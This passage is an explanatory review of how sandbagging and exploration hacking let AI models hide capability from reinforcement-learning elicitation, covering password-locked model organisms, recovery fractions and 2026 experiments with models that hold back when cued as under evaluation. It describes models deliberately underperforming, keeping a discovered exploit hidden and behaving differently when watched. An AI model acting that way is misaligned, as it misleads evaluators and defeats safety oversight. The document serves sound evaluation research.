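# Estimating how much withheld capability remains after reinforcement-learning elicitation

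## What reinforcement learning can leave hidden, and why a score is only a lower bound

Elicitation is any procedure, such as prompting, supplying tools or further training, meant to make an AI model perform a task as well as it can. Evaluators need it because a language model may fail under one wording of a question and succeed under another, so its first answer is a poor guide to its ability. Developers test new models for dangerous skills, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a pathogen, and treat a low score as a reason to think release is safe. This inference is only as reliable as the elicitation behind the score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists it among the premises on which safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often rest.

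Some developers therefore go beyond prompting and use reinforcement learning. They train the model on the dangerous task, reward success, and measure how much its score rises. A score that stays low after this training makes the case for safety look stronger, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model does during training. A model that never tries its best answers may keep its skill without revealing it, and the evaluator then has to estimate how much remains hidden.

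### How the training works

A language model writes by repeatedly sampling a token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, determine this distribution. Because the tokens are sampled, the model may give different answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The trainer samples many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, and it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

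Better than what? In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training models that reason at length, the comparison is with the other attempts at the same question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe its use on the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the trainer samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and computes for rollout i the advantage

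A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose 2 rollouts in a group of 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38.

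If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined, and standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The same happens if all 16 succeed. In both cases the rewards for that question do not change the weights, so 16 near misses have the same effect as 16 nonsense answers. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 28 to 45% of training batches across five model sizes, and it was not visible in the ordinary loss and accuracy curves.

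A group of G attempts at a question is usable for training only if it contains both successes and failures. If the model solves the question with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, which for small p is close to Gp, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. With groups of 16, a question that the model solves once in a hundred attempts yields a usable group about 15% of the time, and a question that it solves once in a million attempts yields one usable group in about 62,500.

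What a run can teach therefore depends on exploration, the variety of things the model tries. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples, doesn't depend on exploration because the examples come from outside the model. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, uses a learned prediction of reward where GRPO uses the group average, but Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploration Hacking* that it too settles on a mediocre strategy if the model never tries a better one.

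When reinforcement learning leaves a skill hidden, the cause is the sampling, not the training objective. Many versions of reinforcement learning maximise reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for straying from a reference model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that in the ideal solution an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), where R is its reward. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001. At that value, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make even a one-in-a-billion answer far more likely than all the failing ones. Training would therefore find the hidden skill at once if it could score every possible answer, but in practice it scores only the answers it samples.

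### Ceiling, remaining gap and recovery fraction

The ceiling is the best performance a model could give on a stated task with stated tools, time and computing budget. The remaining gap is the ceiling minus the best performance that elicitation has shown. Where researchers know how much skill a model hides, they can also compute a recovery fraction, the share of the hidden gap that a method restores:

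recovery fraction = (score after elicitation − suppressed score) / (ceiling − suppressed score).

Suppose a model could score 80% on a test but scores 20% while holding back and 65% after elicitation. Elicitation has recovered 45 of the 60 withheld percentage points, so the recovery fraction is 0.75 and the remaining gap is 15 points. An evaluator cannot compute either figure for an ordinary model, because both depend on the ceiling (here 80%), which is unknown. Recovery fractions therefore come from experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a behaviour such as holding back. In these experiments, researchers can estimate the ceiling by testing the same model without the suppression.

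The stated conditions matter a good deal. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a claim about what a model can do that omits how the capability was elicited as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of flaw (buffer overflows). A project called Naptime then improved the scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, without changing the model's weights. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The ceiling therefore depends on the scaffolding and the number of attempts, which is why there are measures such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

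### Three explanations of a flat result

If the reward stays flat for a whole training run, the model may lack the skill, or it may be holding back. The search may also have failed because bad luck or a poor set-up kept good attempts from being sampled or rewarded.

Failed searches are common in practice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, lists checks for a reward stuck at zero, including whether rewards vary within groups, whether the program that extracts the model's answer works, and whether the formatting reward is set up correctly. A model that writes the right number in the wrong place may earn nothing. If the reward is above zero but the rate of solved tasks does not rise, Verma first asks whether the model is capable of the task.

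Reinforcement learning can stall even when it is set up correctly. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which a group of attempts almost never contains a success. On its hard set of problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. When the trainer started the model partway into a known solution, a substantial fraction of the dead-zone problems became learnable. On those problems, the flat reward had reflected where the search began rather than the limit of what the model could learn to do.

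Sandbagging means that a model deliberately underperforms on a test or task. Exploration hacking means that it strategically avoids certain behaviour during reinforcement learning to influence what the training produces. Sandbagging on a test distorts one measurement, but exploration hacking also undermines the training that was supposed to correct it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives the example of a model that has read source code and discovered a flaw in Linux that nobody else knows about. Its developers reward it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model prefers to keep the flaw for later use, and can act on that preference reliably, the flaw will never appear in a rollout and the training will have nothing to reinforce.

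This case is easy for the model because it already knows which action to avoid, and that action looks nothing like the ones that fail. Redwood Research expects the strategy to be much harder when either condition is missing. A model that does not know which of its ideas would succeed may try the right one by accident. If good and bad answers resemble each other, rewarding a slightly better answer can also make the best one more likely.

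This possibility matters to an evaluator even if no current model behaves this way, though Jang and colleagues did build models that kept skills hidden during reinforcement learning. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking* observes that a model that completely avoids using a skill can produce the same reward curve as a run that has simply failed. The same paper describes a model that lets its score improve but keeps it below the level that would alarm the developers, so a rising curve doesn't rule out withheld capability either.

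Of the three explanations, a broken set-up is the easiest to exclude. Jang and colleagues apply the same training to a control model with no suppression, and if the control improves, the set-up works. Missing skill and withheld skill are harder to tell apart. Researchers know that a model organism has the skill, but outside the laboratory, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), sandbagging is difficult to detect because it is measured against the model's capability, which may be unknown.

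### Skill the model has and skill it could learn

Some skills are latent, meaning the weights already support them and the right conditions would bring them out. The model lacks other skills but could learn them with training. Redwood Research accordingly distinguishes models that hide skills they have from models that avoid learning new ones. The ceiling, as defined above, applies to the model as it stands. Training that teaches the task may push the score above the original model's ceiling, and Redwood Research warns that countermeasures against exploration hacking could do this by accident during a capability test.

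Whether a skill is latent or absent matters in practice. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that people with few resources may be able to draw out a latent skill with little data and computing power, while teaching a model a new skill is harder. They also note that a latent skill and an absent one can look the same from the model's behavior alone.

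Li and Liu explain that a skill shouldn't count as present just because the model gives the right answer some probability. A language model assigns a probability above zero to very many sequences of tokens, so by this standard it can do almost anything. They ask instead whether a behaviour lies within "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce on a finite budget. Similarly, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the chance of sampling a correct solution exceeds some margin. That definition is sensible for someone who wants useful work from a model, but wrong for someone who fears the model, because a skill that it reliably withholds would count as absent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a more suitable definition for this purpose from philosophers, under which a system has a capability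 if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'".

Reinforcement learning responds only to the probability that the model samples an answer. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove for a simplified class of language models that the number of scored attempts needed for training grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting model's probability of giving the correct answer. If the starting model produces that answer hardly more often than blind guessing would, the number can grow exponentially with the answer's length. The result doesn't depend on why α is small, so for the same α, an answer that the model systematically avoids takes as many attempts to train as one that it could find only by luck.

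To say that a model is exploration hacking, then, one needs some evidence of skill besides the sampling rate. Jang and colleagues build this into their formal definition. It requires, first, that on some sizeable part of the training tasks the model produces the behaviour the developer wants with extremely low probability. Second, the model must have the latent capability, which they recognise by either of two tests:

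- *Prompt sensitivity.* There is a prompt of similar meaning on which the model does produce the behaviour with substantial probability.
- *Parameter proximity.* There is a nearby set of weights, within some small distance δ of the model's own, that produces the behaviour on the original prompts.

They call these "possible heuristics" and invite improvements, and the caution is warranted. The second test depends on the distance δ. If δ is large enough, the test includes weights that have newly learned the skill. Both tests can show that a skill is present but not that it is absent. A prompt that unlocks the skill proves the model had it, but if a hundred prompts fail, another might still work. Neither test measures motive. A model that fails because a prompt is badly worded, and succeeds once the prompt is reworded, meets both conditions of the formal definition without acting strategically.

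### What 6.4 million rollouts can establish

Some arithmetic shows how much a long training run can miss. Assume that the model's policy, its probability of giving each possible answer, stays fixed while the trainer draws 6.4 million rollouts. This number is realistic, since Guo and colleagues drew about 5.3 million by sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps.

If a successful strategy has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, the trainer should expect to see it about 6 times, and the chance of never seeing it is about 0.2%. If its chance per rollout is one in a billion, the expected number of appearances is 0.0064, and the chance of seeing it even once is about 1 in 160. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the trainer would need about 3 billion rollouts, or roughly 470 runs of this size.

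The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the success probability when a run produces no successes. If rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest probability compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for large n. After 6.4 million failures, this upper bound is about 4.7 in ten million.

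That bound is weaker than it looks because the 6.4 million attempts cover many questions, so it limits only the average success rate across them. For a single question, 16 failures in 16 attempts exclude only success rates above about 17%. The bound also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy in any real run. One early success can raise the probability of the next, and training on other rewarded behaviour can lower it.

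More importantly, p measures how often this model tends to succeed with these prompts and sampling settings, not what it can do. In the Linux example, the probability of mentioning the flaw might be one in a trillion even though the model has complete knowledge of it. More rollouts would eventually produce a success if failure were a matter of chance, but if the model consistently avoids succeeding, they mainly tighten the bound on its willingness.

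### Why the upper bound is the hard one

An elicited score is a lower bound on a model's ceiling. If the model solves 40% of a set of tasks under stated conditions, its ceiling under those conditions is at least about 40%, provided that the grading is right, the answers haven't leaked, lucky guesses don't account for the successes, and the elicitation didn't teach the skill. Evaluators can check most of these assumptions, but they have no comparable way to check that the ceiling isn't higher than the score. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a method has drawn out all of a model's capability.

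*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) calls it a commonplace that a score is only a lower bound, and gives a deeper reason for it. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw is able, in principle, to discard some of them and answer as a weaker model would. If the imitation is exact, no behavioural test can tell the two apart. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that an ability is absent must therefore assume that the model cooperated. The result applies to perfect imitation, and Mahran's theory doesn't address whether a given model could achieve it. Real models may make slips that evaluators can detect, but the absence of slips is only weak evidence that a model cooperated.

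Methods that edit a model's weights or internal activity also rely on assumptions. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) agrees that prompting tests give lower bounds, and cites an argument that such editing gives more conservative, "upper-bound" estimates. But a score obtained by editing shows only what that edit achieved. To treat it as an upper bound on what prompts could achieve, we would need a separate argument that the editing is at least as effective as the best prompt.

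Evaluators can sometimes argue for an upper bound on a model's ability. Redwood Research considers a chess-playing model that evaluators fine-tune on grandmasters' games. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster afterwards, it probably could not play at that level before, because the training would otherwise have raised its play to the standard of the examples. This upper bound is useful, but it assumes that the fine-tuning worked and that the model had no winning method of its own that imitating human games would fail to bring out.

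## Password-locked models: a first test with a known ceiling

To measure how much skill an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose hidden skill they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password is the ceiling and the score without it is the suppressed score, so researchers can compute a recovery fraction for any elicitation method that doesn't use the password.

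Roger proposed the idea in an earlier post, *Password-locked models*, and predicted that these models would look much weaker than they are under prompting, would sometimes look weaker under reinforcement learning, and could not look weaker after supervised fine-tuning on good examples. The 2024 experiments largely support these predictions.

### How the lock works

The researchers fine-tuned a capable model on problems that came with the password and a strong answer, and on problems that came with no password, or a wrong one, and an answer from a much weaker model. The default password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", was placed before and after the problem. Four in five of the examples with weak answers carried a decoy such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so the model could not treat any odd sentence as the password.

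The weak answers usually came from Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. On its own it often made no real attempt at the task, so the team first trained it to imitate the strong model. Its answers were therefore clumsy copies of the strong model's.

Prompting did not unlock the model on mathematics problems. Greenblatt and colleagues tried up to ten worked examples in the prompt and two simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), but only text very close to the real password raised the score. An evaluator using only prompts would have reported the weak model's score.

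The ceiling has to be the locked model's own score with the password, not the score of the strong model it imitates, because locking can do some damage. Models trained with a different password for each subject scored lower with the right password, and higher without it, than models trained with a single password. The score with the password is also only the best performance anyone has seen from the model, and further training might exceed it. It is still a far better reference point than evaluators usually have, because a locked model has the skill by construction. When fine-tuning makes a safety-trained model give harmful answers, by contrast, nobody can be sure whether the training uncovered a skill or put it back.

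### How many demonstrations it takes

The team used five tasks:

- *Programming:* 3,837 problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve.
- *Mathematics:* the 12,500 competition-style problems of the MATH dataset.
- *Code critique:* 3,726 deliberately broken programs, for which the model must explain what is wrong.
- *Multiple choice:* 15,439 questions from MMLU, a test covering school and professional subjects.
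- *A toy task:* applying a chain of simple functions to four numbers, for very small models trained from nothing.

For the first four, the strong models had about seven billion parameters. Locking, elicitation and the final test each used different problems, so a model could not raise its score by memorising answers.

On tasks that call for a long answer, a single good demonstration, shown to the model hundreds of times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024), eight examples restored most of the original score on MATH. MMLU took a few hundred, probably because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and carries little information, while a full solution shows the model in some detail what kind of answer to give.

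The examples seem to change which of two existing behaviours the model produces, since so few could hardly have taught it competition mathematics. Something similar happens outside these experiments. Roger (2025) points out in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* that a model trained to refuse harmful requests can resist a lot of clever prompting and then comply after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

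### Transfer, and the recovery fractions

An evaluator checking for many skills will not have demonstrations of all of them. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a task and measured the score across all of its parts. They divided MATH by subject and by difficulty, divided MMLU by subject, and locked one model on both programming and mathematics.

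The plots allow a rough estimate of the recovery fraction. The table uses the lowest value marked on each axis as the score after elicitation and the highest as the ceiling, which should make the estimate fairly pessimistic. Individual points can lie slightly outside the marked range, so the second decimal place is not reliable.

| Demonstrations from one part of | Suppressed score | Marked range of scores after elicitation and with the password | Recovery fraction |
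|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, by subject | 0.03 | 0.45 to 0.46 | about 0.98 |
| MATH, by difficulty | 0.04 | 0.49 to 0.51 | about 0.96 |
| Programming and MATH | 0.05 | 0.275 to 0.300 | about 0.90 |
| MMLU, by subject | 0.35 | 0.5 to 0.6 | about 0.6 |

For MATH, the calculation is (0.45 − 0.03) / (0.46 − 0.03), or 0.42 / 0.43. The MMLU figure is low partly because transfer varied between subjects, and partly because the hidden gap is only about 25 points, so an error in reading the plot changes the result more.

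The most striking result is the transfer from programming to mathematics. Roger reports that the mathematics score rose from about 5% to about 30% after training on mathematics, and to nearly 28% after training on programming demonstrations alone, which is about 92% of the gain. Transfer also occurred when each subject had its own password.

Roger notes that this depends on the model being unable to anticipate which subject the evaluator will train on. A locked model cannot anticipate this, but a model that sandbags by choice might. If it knew that its evaluators had good solutions for programming but not for mathematics, it could perform at full ability in programming and hold back only in mathematics. Training on programming would then have no sandbagging to correct. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing at random which skills to train on, provided they could have produced demonstrations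 for any of them.

### Reinforcement learning depends on where it starts

An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. The simplest method in the study is expert iteration. In each round, the model answers 640 problems once each, a program marks the answers, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the best 64. Fifty rounds produce 32,000 answers. The team also used repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. They tried proximal policy optimization too, but had difficulty getting it to work.

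On programming and code critique, both methods recovered more than half of the hidden performance, but only if the weak model was good enough. Results got worse as the weak model shrank from Pythia-7B to Pythia-1B and then to a version with 400 million parameters. Reinforcement learning did worse on MATH, where Pythia-1B performs very poorly, than on the other tasks. In the extreme case, where the locked model imitated a fixed random distribution over tokens, there was essentially nothing for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

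The model's initial accuracy matters so much in expert iteration because of how the trainer selects training data. If 10% of the 640 answers are correct, the trainer can fill all 64 places in the training set with correct answers. At 3%, roughly the suppressed score on MATH, about 19 answers are correct, and the trainer fills the other 45 places with wrong answers picked at random. If no answers are correct, the model trains on 64 of its own wrong answers.

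Reinforcement learning probably worked better in these tests than it would in a real case. The weak model had learned to imitate the strong one, so its attempts sometimes succeeded, and each success provided a signal for training. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a real model might explore too little to provide any such signal.

### What demonstrations guarantee

Demonstrations don't depend on the model's own attempts, which is why they can set a limit on hidden skill that reinforcement learning cannot. Redwood Research puts the guarantee this way: fine-tuning on examples from outside the model elicits performance up to the lower of two levels, the quality of the examples and the model's ability to imitate them. If D is the first level and I the second, then

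score after training ≥ min(D, I).

This example adds invented ratings to the chess player from the previous section. The model plays at 1800, the level of a strong club player, and its evaluators suspect it is holding back. They fine-tune it on games by grandmasters rated about 2500.

Suppose that it now plays at 2200. That is weaker than the examples, so its ability to imitate them must have limited it, and its ceiling before the training was probably below grandmaster strength (2500). The ceiling could still be anywhere between 2200 and 2500.

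Suppose instead that the model now plays at 2500, matching the examples it was trained on. Those examples may have limited its play, because training to imitate a grandmaster rewards the grandmaster's move even where the model knows a better one. The model could be capable of playing at 3000, and its evaluators would have learned only that it is at least as good as the people it copied.

The locked models show both cases. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained them on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their known ceilings, and more demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap. The researchers apply this result to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which relied on fine-tuning with demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They conclude that a model trained this way may well stop not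 far above its predecessor's level.

In code critique, models trained on the reference critiques never reached the score they achieved with the password, even though those critiques were correct by definition. The team had used reinforcement learning to produce the strong critiques that the password unlocks, and the reference critiques seem to have been hard for the locked models to imitate. When trained on samples of the strong critiques instead, the models came very close to the ceiling. An evaluator with only the reference critiques could have correctly concluded that the model was worse than the references, but would have been wrong to treat its score after training on them as its limit.

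### Using demonstrations to check reinforcement learning

This suggests a way to test whether reinforcement learning has elicited all of a model's withheld capability. The evaluator keeps some good demonstrations out of the reinforcement-learning run, then fine-tunes a copy of the resulting model on them and tests the copy on new problems.

Suppose reinforcement learning has raised a score from 20% to 50%, and the demonstrations are 90% correct. If the copy then scores 65%, and the demonstrations were too few to teach the skill, reinforcement learning had left at least 15 points hidden. If the copy stays at 50%, the reinforcement-learning result becomes more credible, because the demonstrations could have raised the score well past 50% and the two kinds of training fail for different reasons. The demonstrations must be clearly more accurate than the score they are used to check. If they were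 only 50% correct, training on them would pull the model towards 50% whether its ceiling was 50% or 95%, so a copy that stayed at 50% would reveal very little.

Experiments with the locked models provide some evidence that the check can catch a failed run. When the weak behaviour was random, reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden skill, but supervised fine-tuning still recovered it with only slightly more examples than usual. An evaluator who stopped after reinforcement learning would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the skill, and a modest set of demonstrations would have exposed the mistake.

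The same examples could also be used for training. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends fine-tuning the model on good human examples before reinforcement learning, so that its search starts from strategies at least as good as the humans'. This should improve the run, but examples used this way are no longer an independent check on the result. Where eight examples are enough to unlock a skill, an evaluator can easily collect a separate set for each purpose. Where good examples take an expert weeks to produce, choosing how to use them is harder, and a developer who wants the highest score will be tempted to use them all for training.

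### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the examples an evaluator can get. There may be none for the most worrying skills, because no human has those skills. Even for ordinary skills, people can't easily write the very long chains of thought that reasoning models produce before they answer. Redwood Research considers these chains too expensive to obtain except by sampling from a reasoning model. Human experts can correct part of a chain or rate single steps, but it is unclear how good such partial examples need to be.

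A model's best method may also differ from a human's. Redwood Research imagines testing whether a model can hack at a human level by training it on records of human hackers. The model fails, but it might have succeeded by breaking the problem up differently, or by reasoning in a way that would be useless to a person. Its failure therefore sets a limit only on how well it can hack using human methods, while the evaluator wanted to know how well it can hack by any method. The chess example assumed that a model that can play at 2500 can probably imitate people who do. That is plausible for chess, where the quality of a move doesn't depend on who finds it, but much less plausible for a week of work on a computer network.

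A remaining difficulty is that a model may recognise text it did not write. If the demonstrations are plainly someone else's work or below the model's own standard, fine-tuning may teach it to perform well only on problems that look like these and hold back everywhere else. Redwood Research also sees a reason to doubt this. The model has no memory from one example to the next, so it would have to predict what the demonstrations will look like and confine its good performance to those cases, all within the computation that produces a single token. That sounds difficult, though nobody has shown that it is impossible. Evaluators can partly guard against it by drawing the training and test problems from the same source. A model that performs well on everything resembling the training set will then perform well on the test.

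### Gains from a few bad examples

As a sanity check, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on samples from the weak model, which show the task done badly. Scores went up on two of the four main tasks.

The effect is strongest when the examples are very few and the repetition is extreme. In one experiment, the team trained a model locked on mathematics 200 times over on two poor solutions, and it became substantially better at mathematics. Adding random noise to the weights did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come just from disrupting the lock. It seems to happen partly because even a poor solution contains some tokens that the strong behaviour predicts better than the weak one does, and memorising those tokens favours the strong behaviour. When the team excluded them from the training, the effect fell by about half, and there is no good explanation for the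 half that remained.

This only slightly undermines the main results, because the gains were small compared with those from good demonstrations and peaked at about four times as many repetitions as the main experiments used. Such a gain would also give an evaluator unusually clean evidence that the model already had the skill, since two wrong solutions can't teach it to solve problems correctly.

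This result is also a reason for caution about the locks, which can apparently open for reasons unrelated to the quality of the examples. The team found no mitigation that worked across models and tasks. The effect did not carry over to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, which became no more willing to answer harmful questions after memorising a few refusals than after other fine-tuning. Examples of intermediate quality had a weaker and less consistent effect, although using a small amount of them before reinforcement learning seemed to speed it up.

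### Harder locks

A recovery fraction depends on both the elicitation method and the lock, so a high one may only mean that the lock was weak. The Elicitation Game, a 2025 study, aimed to build stronger locks. Besides ordinary password-locked models, it used models locked by a method based on circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity leading to an unwanted output. The tests were multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and open-ended programming problems.

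On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, and combining techniques worked better than using one alone. This differs markedly from the 2024 result on MMLU, where the researchers had trained the model to ignore worked examples in the prompt. The skill was much harder to recover on programming tasks. With the circuit-broken models, only fine-tuning on the task and training against refusals recovered it. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, failed even on the multiple-choice questions.

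The ranking of methods therefore depends on the lock and the task. An evaluator who calibrated prompting on the multiple-choice questions and then relied on it for programming would have made a large error. Fine-tuning worked in both studies, which is the best evidence so far for preferring it wherever evaluators have access to the weights.

### What an artificial lock leaves unproved

Researchers added these locks with a little fine-tuning, so they may be easy to undo the same way. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on the toy task, with models of 18 million parameters. Some models learned the task and were locked afterwards, while others learned the task and the lock together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but they did unlock. This is reassuring, but the test covered only very small models composing functions.

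A deeper difference is that a locked model was trained on strong solutions alongside the password, so its weights already encode the good behaviour. A model with a new way to break into computers would have had no such examples and would have to work out the method as it went. In a variant of the 2024 experiment that comes slightly closer to this case, the team trained a model to solve problems well in English and badly in Spanish with an unfamiliar notation. A few good Spanish solutions unlocked the skill, although the model had seen none during locking. However, solving mathematics problems in Spanish is only a small step from solving them in English.

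A locked model also does nothing to resist training that erodes its simple password rule. In a companion post, Roger and Greenblatt warn that a model trying to hide its skill might influence how its training generalises, in which case their reinforcement-learning results could be considerably too optimistic. They propose having an opposing team retrain the model periodically during elicitation to simulate a model that adapts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) likewise cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning.

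The researchers claim fairly little. In slides from November 2024, Krasheninnikov called the results a moderate reason to doubt that sandbagging would succeed where good demonstrations exist, and a weaker reason where evaluators have only reinforcement learning. Roger and Greenblatt thought it likely that a hundred ideal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap on tasks as narrow as MATH, even in a scheming model of the current type. Roger said he would be "shocked" if supervised fine-tuning gave very different results on much larger models, but was less sure about reinforcement learning. A larger model might recognise good performance more readily and so learn faster from reward, but it might also imitate a weak model more reliably and so produce fewer of the accidental successes that reinforcement learning needs to recover the capability.

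## Two experiments of 2026 in which capability survived reinforcement learning

The password-locked models copied a weaker model, so they sometimes solved a problem by accident, and reinforcement learning could build on those successes. Two experiments from 2026 had less encouraging results. In April, Jang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning barely changed some of the scores of models they had trained to hold back on chosen tasks. In September, Brown, Kirch and colleagues described models whose attempts to hold back were clumsy. The training penalised and corrected these attempts, but progress on most questions hardly carried over to the questions the models were told to fail.

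### How ordinary tasks revealed the ceiling

Jang and colleagues' main programming test used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks in which a model completes a Python function from a description. A program then runs each solution against an average of 5.6 tests. The model was a modified version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B. It held back only when the task contained a line of code that loads Inspect, software developed by the UK AI Security Institute and used in many safety evaluations.

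Without the cue, the model passed about 65% of the tests, as the original model did. With the cue, it passed about 20%. The same weights produced both scores, so neither missing skill nor damage from the modification can explain the 45-point difference. The password played the same role in the 2024 experiments, but there the model performed well only when given the password. Here the model performs well by default and badly only when it appears to be under evaluation, which is closer to the case that worries evaluators.

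Scores on ordinary tasks give a good estimate of the ceiling only for skills that the modification did not affect. The modified model had the same general knowledge as the original but was worse at school mathematics, so its score on ordinary mathematics tasks would have understated what the original could do.

The choice of measure also affects the estimated gap. The original model passed about 65% of the tests but solved about 50% of the problems on a single attempt, because a program that fails one test out of six has not solved the problem. An evaluator who compared a ceiling measured in tests passed with a plateau measured in problems solved would find a gap of about 15 points even if the two were equal on the same measure.

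The final scores came from 227 problems not used in training, with four attempts at each. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points if the attempts are independent, and about 6.5 points if the four attempts at a problem always agree. The scores are precise enough to rule out the recovery of a 45-point gap, but a gain of a few points could go unnoticed in a "flat" score.

### What the reward curves looked like

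Jang and colleagues then used GRPO to try to restore the programming skill. For the strongly trained models, the score on tasks with the cue stayed flat for the whole run, while the score on ordinary tasks stayed high. The result held under three other training configurations, which varied the learning rate, batch size, sampling randomness and one form of regularisation, so an evaluator who suspected poor tuning and tried again with those settings would have seen much the same curve.

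Models trained more lightly did recover, reaching two to three times their initial score on tasks with the cue. This shows that the reward, the tasks and the algorithm could bring out the skill, so a broken set-up doesn't explain the flat curve.

A second experiment compared a modified model with an unmodified control. Both models had a simulated search tool and answered multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a public benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. With the same reinforcement learning, the control improved on all the questions. The modified model improved on ordinary questions but became less accurate on questions marked as part of an evaluation, even though the reward favoured correct answers.

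Both models also learned to search more often. The reward included a bonus for using the search tool, so the total could rise while accuracy fell. Plotting accuracy separately is useful because an evaluator who plotted only the total reward might have concluded that the training was working.

### The error from taking the plateau as the ceiling

Suppose an evaluator knew only the flat programming curve and took 20% as the model's ceiling. The recovery fraction would be

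(20 − 20) / (65 − 20) = 0,

so the training had recovered none of the hidden skill. The evaluator would have underestimated the model by 45 points and credited it with less than a third of what it could do. If the developer's rule was to add safeguards at 40%, the model would have passed as safe with room to spare. Testing on more problems would only have narrowed the margin of error around the wrong number.

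Supervised fine-tuning exposed the mistake by returning both models to their ordinary level. Jang and colleagues collected solutions written by Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that they assumed to be trustworthy, and fine-tuned the models on the half that passed the most tests, about 5,000 in total. The lightly trained model recovered after about 80 steps and the strongly trained one after about 100. At 256 examples per step, 100 steps is about five passes through the collection. The 5,000 solutions are far more than the handful of examples that unlocked some password-locked models, but the team didn't report how few would have been enough.

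Fine-tuning on the 5,000 solutions probably stopped the model from withholding its programming skill and taught it little new. The score on ordinary tasks hardly moved during the fine-tuning, and it should have risen if the solutions had taught the model much about programming. If so, the recovery fraction is close to 1.

The biology result is harder to interpret. Ten steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy on the marked questions from 80% to 98%, the level the control model reached after reinforcement learning. A score of 80% looks like full performance, and few evaluators would have suspected that the model could reach 98%. But 98% is what a model could do after training, and some of the gain may come from learning to use the search tool. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of what reinforcement learning should have achieved, but it is less certain as an estimate of how much capability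 was withheld at the start.

The fine-tuning test also had favourable conditions, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. The smaller model came from the same family and reasoned in a similar style. If it had solved only about 5% of the problems, it would have supplied far fewer good solutions, and the result might have been different. Some of the training problems contained the cue, which the smaller model ignored, so the team had examples of good work in the situation where the larger model held back. In their summary of the work, Jang, Falck and colleagues add that for the most advanced skills, developers use reinforcement learning to discover good demonstrations in the first place.

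### How far the result extends

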